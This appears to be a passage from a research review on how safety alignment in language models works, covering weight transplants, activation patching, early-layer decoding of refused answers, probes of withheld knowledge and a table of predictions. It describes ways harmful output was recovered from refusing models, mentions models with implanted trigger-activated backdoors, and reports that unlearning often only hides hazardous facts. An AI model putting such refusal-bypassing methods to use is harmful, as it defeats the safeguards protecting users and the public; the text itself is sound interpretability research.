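Copying weights between models is another way to find out what safety training adds. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) replaced some of a model's weights with those of an aligned model that had the same architecture but different safety training. They did this for two pairs of models, in which the models receiving the weights were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each hybrid on 30 harmful prompts from each of three test sets. They chose prompts that the aligned model refused and the other model answered, so any refusal by the hybrid came from the copied weights.

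| Weights copied | Qwen pair, refusals out of 30 on each set | Llama pair, refusals out of 30 on each set |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

The MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. The comparisons were uneven because the MLPs contain about seven times as many weights as the attention steps in the Qwen pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair. Still, a hybrid with all of its attention weights from the unaligned partner refused up to 27 of 30 prompts, so the partner's attention must already have carried enough information about the request for the transplanted MLPs to produce a refusal.

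This fits the idea that models learn to recognize harm during pretraining and learn to refuse during safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* had reached a similar conclusion from measurements inside the models. The transplant alone can't establish this, because Zong and colleagues measured only outputs, and the aligned MLP weights may have transferred recognition of harm as well as refusal.

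Copying more aligned weights didn't always produce more refusals. The researchers divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that gave the highest refusal rate. The block containing layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all six searches, but in five of them, adding further blocks sometimes lowered the refusal rate. In the Qwen pair, the full MLP transplant also produced 11 refusals on 30 harmless prompts, so it didn't make the model refuse only harmful requests.

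Neither pair cleanly compares a model before and after safety training. The DeepSeek partner had already been post-trained by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The paper describes the aligned Llama model as fine-tuned from Llama's instruct variant, which had already received safety training. If its partner is the original base model, the transplant carries the effects of all the instruct training as well as the later safety examples.

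*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) makes a related comparison using activations instead of weights. The researchers look for neurons that behave differently in aligned and unaligned models, then patch the aligned activations into the unaligned model to test their effect on safety. Like other patches from refusing models, this can introduce the refusal it is meant to detect.

Other kinds of fine-tuning also seem to build on what pretraining produced. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). They conclude that fine-tuning reuses the neurons' existing functions. Their fine-tuned models had deliberately implanted flaws, such as bad behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger. They did not study refusal, so their result makes it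 plausible that safety training also reuses existing functions, but does not test this directly.

Reusing existing knowledge of harm would also help explain why safety training needs so few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), adding only 100 safety instructions to 20,000 general ones began to reduce harmfulness, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. It seems unlikely that a model could learn what counts as harmful across many subjects from 100 examples, but learning to decline requests it already represents as harmful seems much easier.

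### The withheld answer persists too

Conversely, when a model refuses a request, its hidden states may still contain the answer it does not output.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, looked for harmful content in the earlier layers of Llama 2 13B chat. When the model generated its first token, they passed hidden states from an earlier layer straight to the final layer. Without this change, the model responded to 39% of the harmful requests. Decoding from layer 25, the best single layer, gave 40%. For 55% of the requests, decoding from at least one of the tested layers after layer 13 produced a response. They conclude that harmful information often remains in earlier layers while later ones apply safeguards.

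Much of the rise from 40% to 55% may come from having 13 attempts instead of one. The intervention also changes only the first token, and the model writes the rest normally. A compliant opening is often enough to produce a harmful continuation, so the early layer need not have contained the rest of the answer. We can't tell from the scores whether it did, because a response counted as harmful if the model merely showed willingness to answer.

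Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They used prompts that bypass refusal to get three chat models to give numbers they often decline to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Then they gave the models the neutral phrase "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained a linear probe to predict the earlier answer from the hidden state at the last token.

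For countries' average IQ, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the models' answers exceeded 0.8, so the predictions accounted for more than 64% of the variation in the answers. For occupations, the correlations were around 0.7 on most questions in Gemma-2-9B, the largest model, and lower in the two smaller models. The probes did worse on political figures and invented names. This test measures only how well the probes predict what the model would say, not whether the answers are true.

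A probe trained on the base model's hidden states and answers sometimes worked on the chat model too, so the information survived instruction tuning in much the same form, at least for some questions. Shone and Dunlap report a similar result for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous facts. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

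Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the chat models actively use the withheld information. They asked the models to compare pairs of countries or occupations, and the resulting rankings correlated with the probe's predictions, above 0.7 for two of the occupation questions. But they had to bypass refusals again to get these comparisons, and they didn't intervene on the hidden states. A country's hidden state presumably also reflects its wealth and region, and a probe could predict a stereotyped answer from those even if the model stored no separate figure for IQ.

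Information in a model's hidden states that favours the response it didn't write can't show which response is its default. The same model can carry a harm signal when it complies and a withheld answer when it refuses, so if such information revealed its true disposition, it would have two opposite defaults. A simpler reading is that the hidden states carry information relevant to both responses, and the context and the weights determine which one the model writes.

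Removing whatever suppresses a response is a better test of the model's default if researchers also run the test on the base model, as Kwon did with prefills. A refusal that returns in the base model can't come from safety training.

### Predictions for three kinds of model

The general-knowledge and safety-prior readings make different predictions in some cases but not in others:

| Model and test | General knowledge predicts | A safety prior predicts | Tested? |
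|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: read the harm signal | Clearly readable | Possibly readable, since pretraining could supply this part | Yes, readable |
| Base model: remove what favours compliance | About as much refusal returns as in the chat model | Much less refusal returns than in the chat model | Partly, with prefills in small Qwen models; mixed result |
| Poorly aligned model: read the harm signal | As readable as in a well-aligned model | Less readable, if safety training created the signal | Yes, about equally readable |
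| Poorly aligned model: re-insert the header | Recovery depends on how well training linked harm to refusal | Weaker recovery, because there is less of a prior | Yes, weaker; fits both |
| Model fine-tuned to comply: read the harm signal | Still readable | Still readable | Yes, mostly readable; fits both |
| Model fine-tuned to comply: undo part of the weight change | Little refusal returns if training removed the link | Refusal returns once the suppression is gone | Yes, with both outcomes, depending on the training |

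The third row is evidence against the idea that safety training creates the harm signal. There could still be a safety prior that uses a harm signal from pretraining, and the transplant and neuron studies make this kind of prior more plausible. Testing for it requires measuring refusal, because a harm probe would give the same reading with or without the prior.

A more decisive experiment would train two chat versions of one pretrained model whose data contained no assistant refusals, one with safety examples and one without. Researchers could then make both answer the same harmful requests and compare the refusal component in their hidden states. If it were equally strong in both, safety training couldn't be its source. If it were stronger in the safety-trained version, and removing the cause of compliance restored refusals only in that version, this would be much stronger evidence for a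 safety prior than a harm probe can provide.
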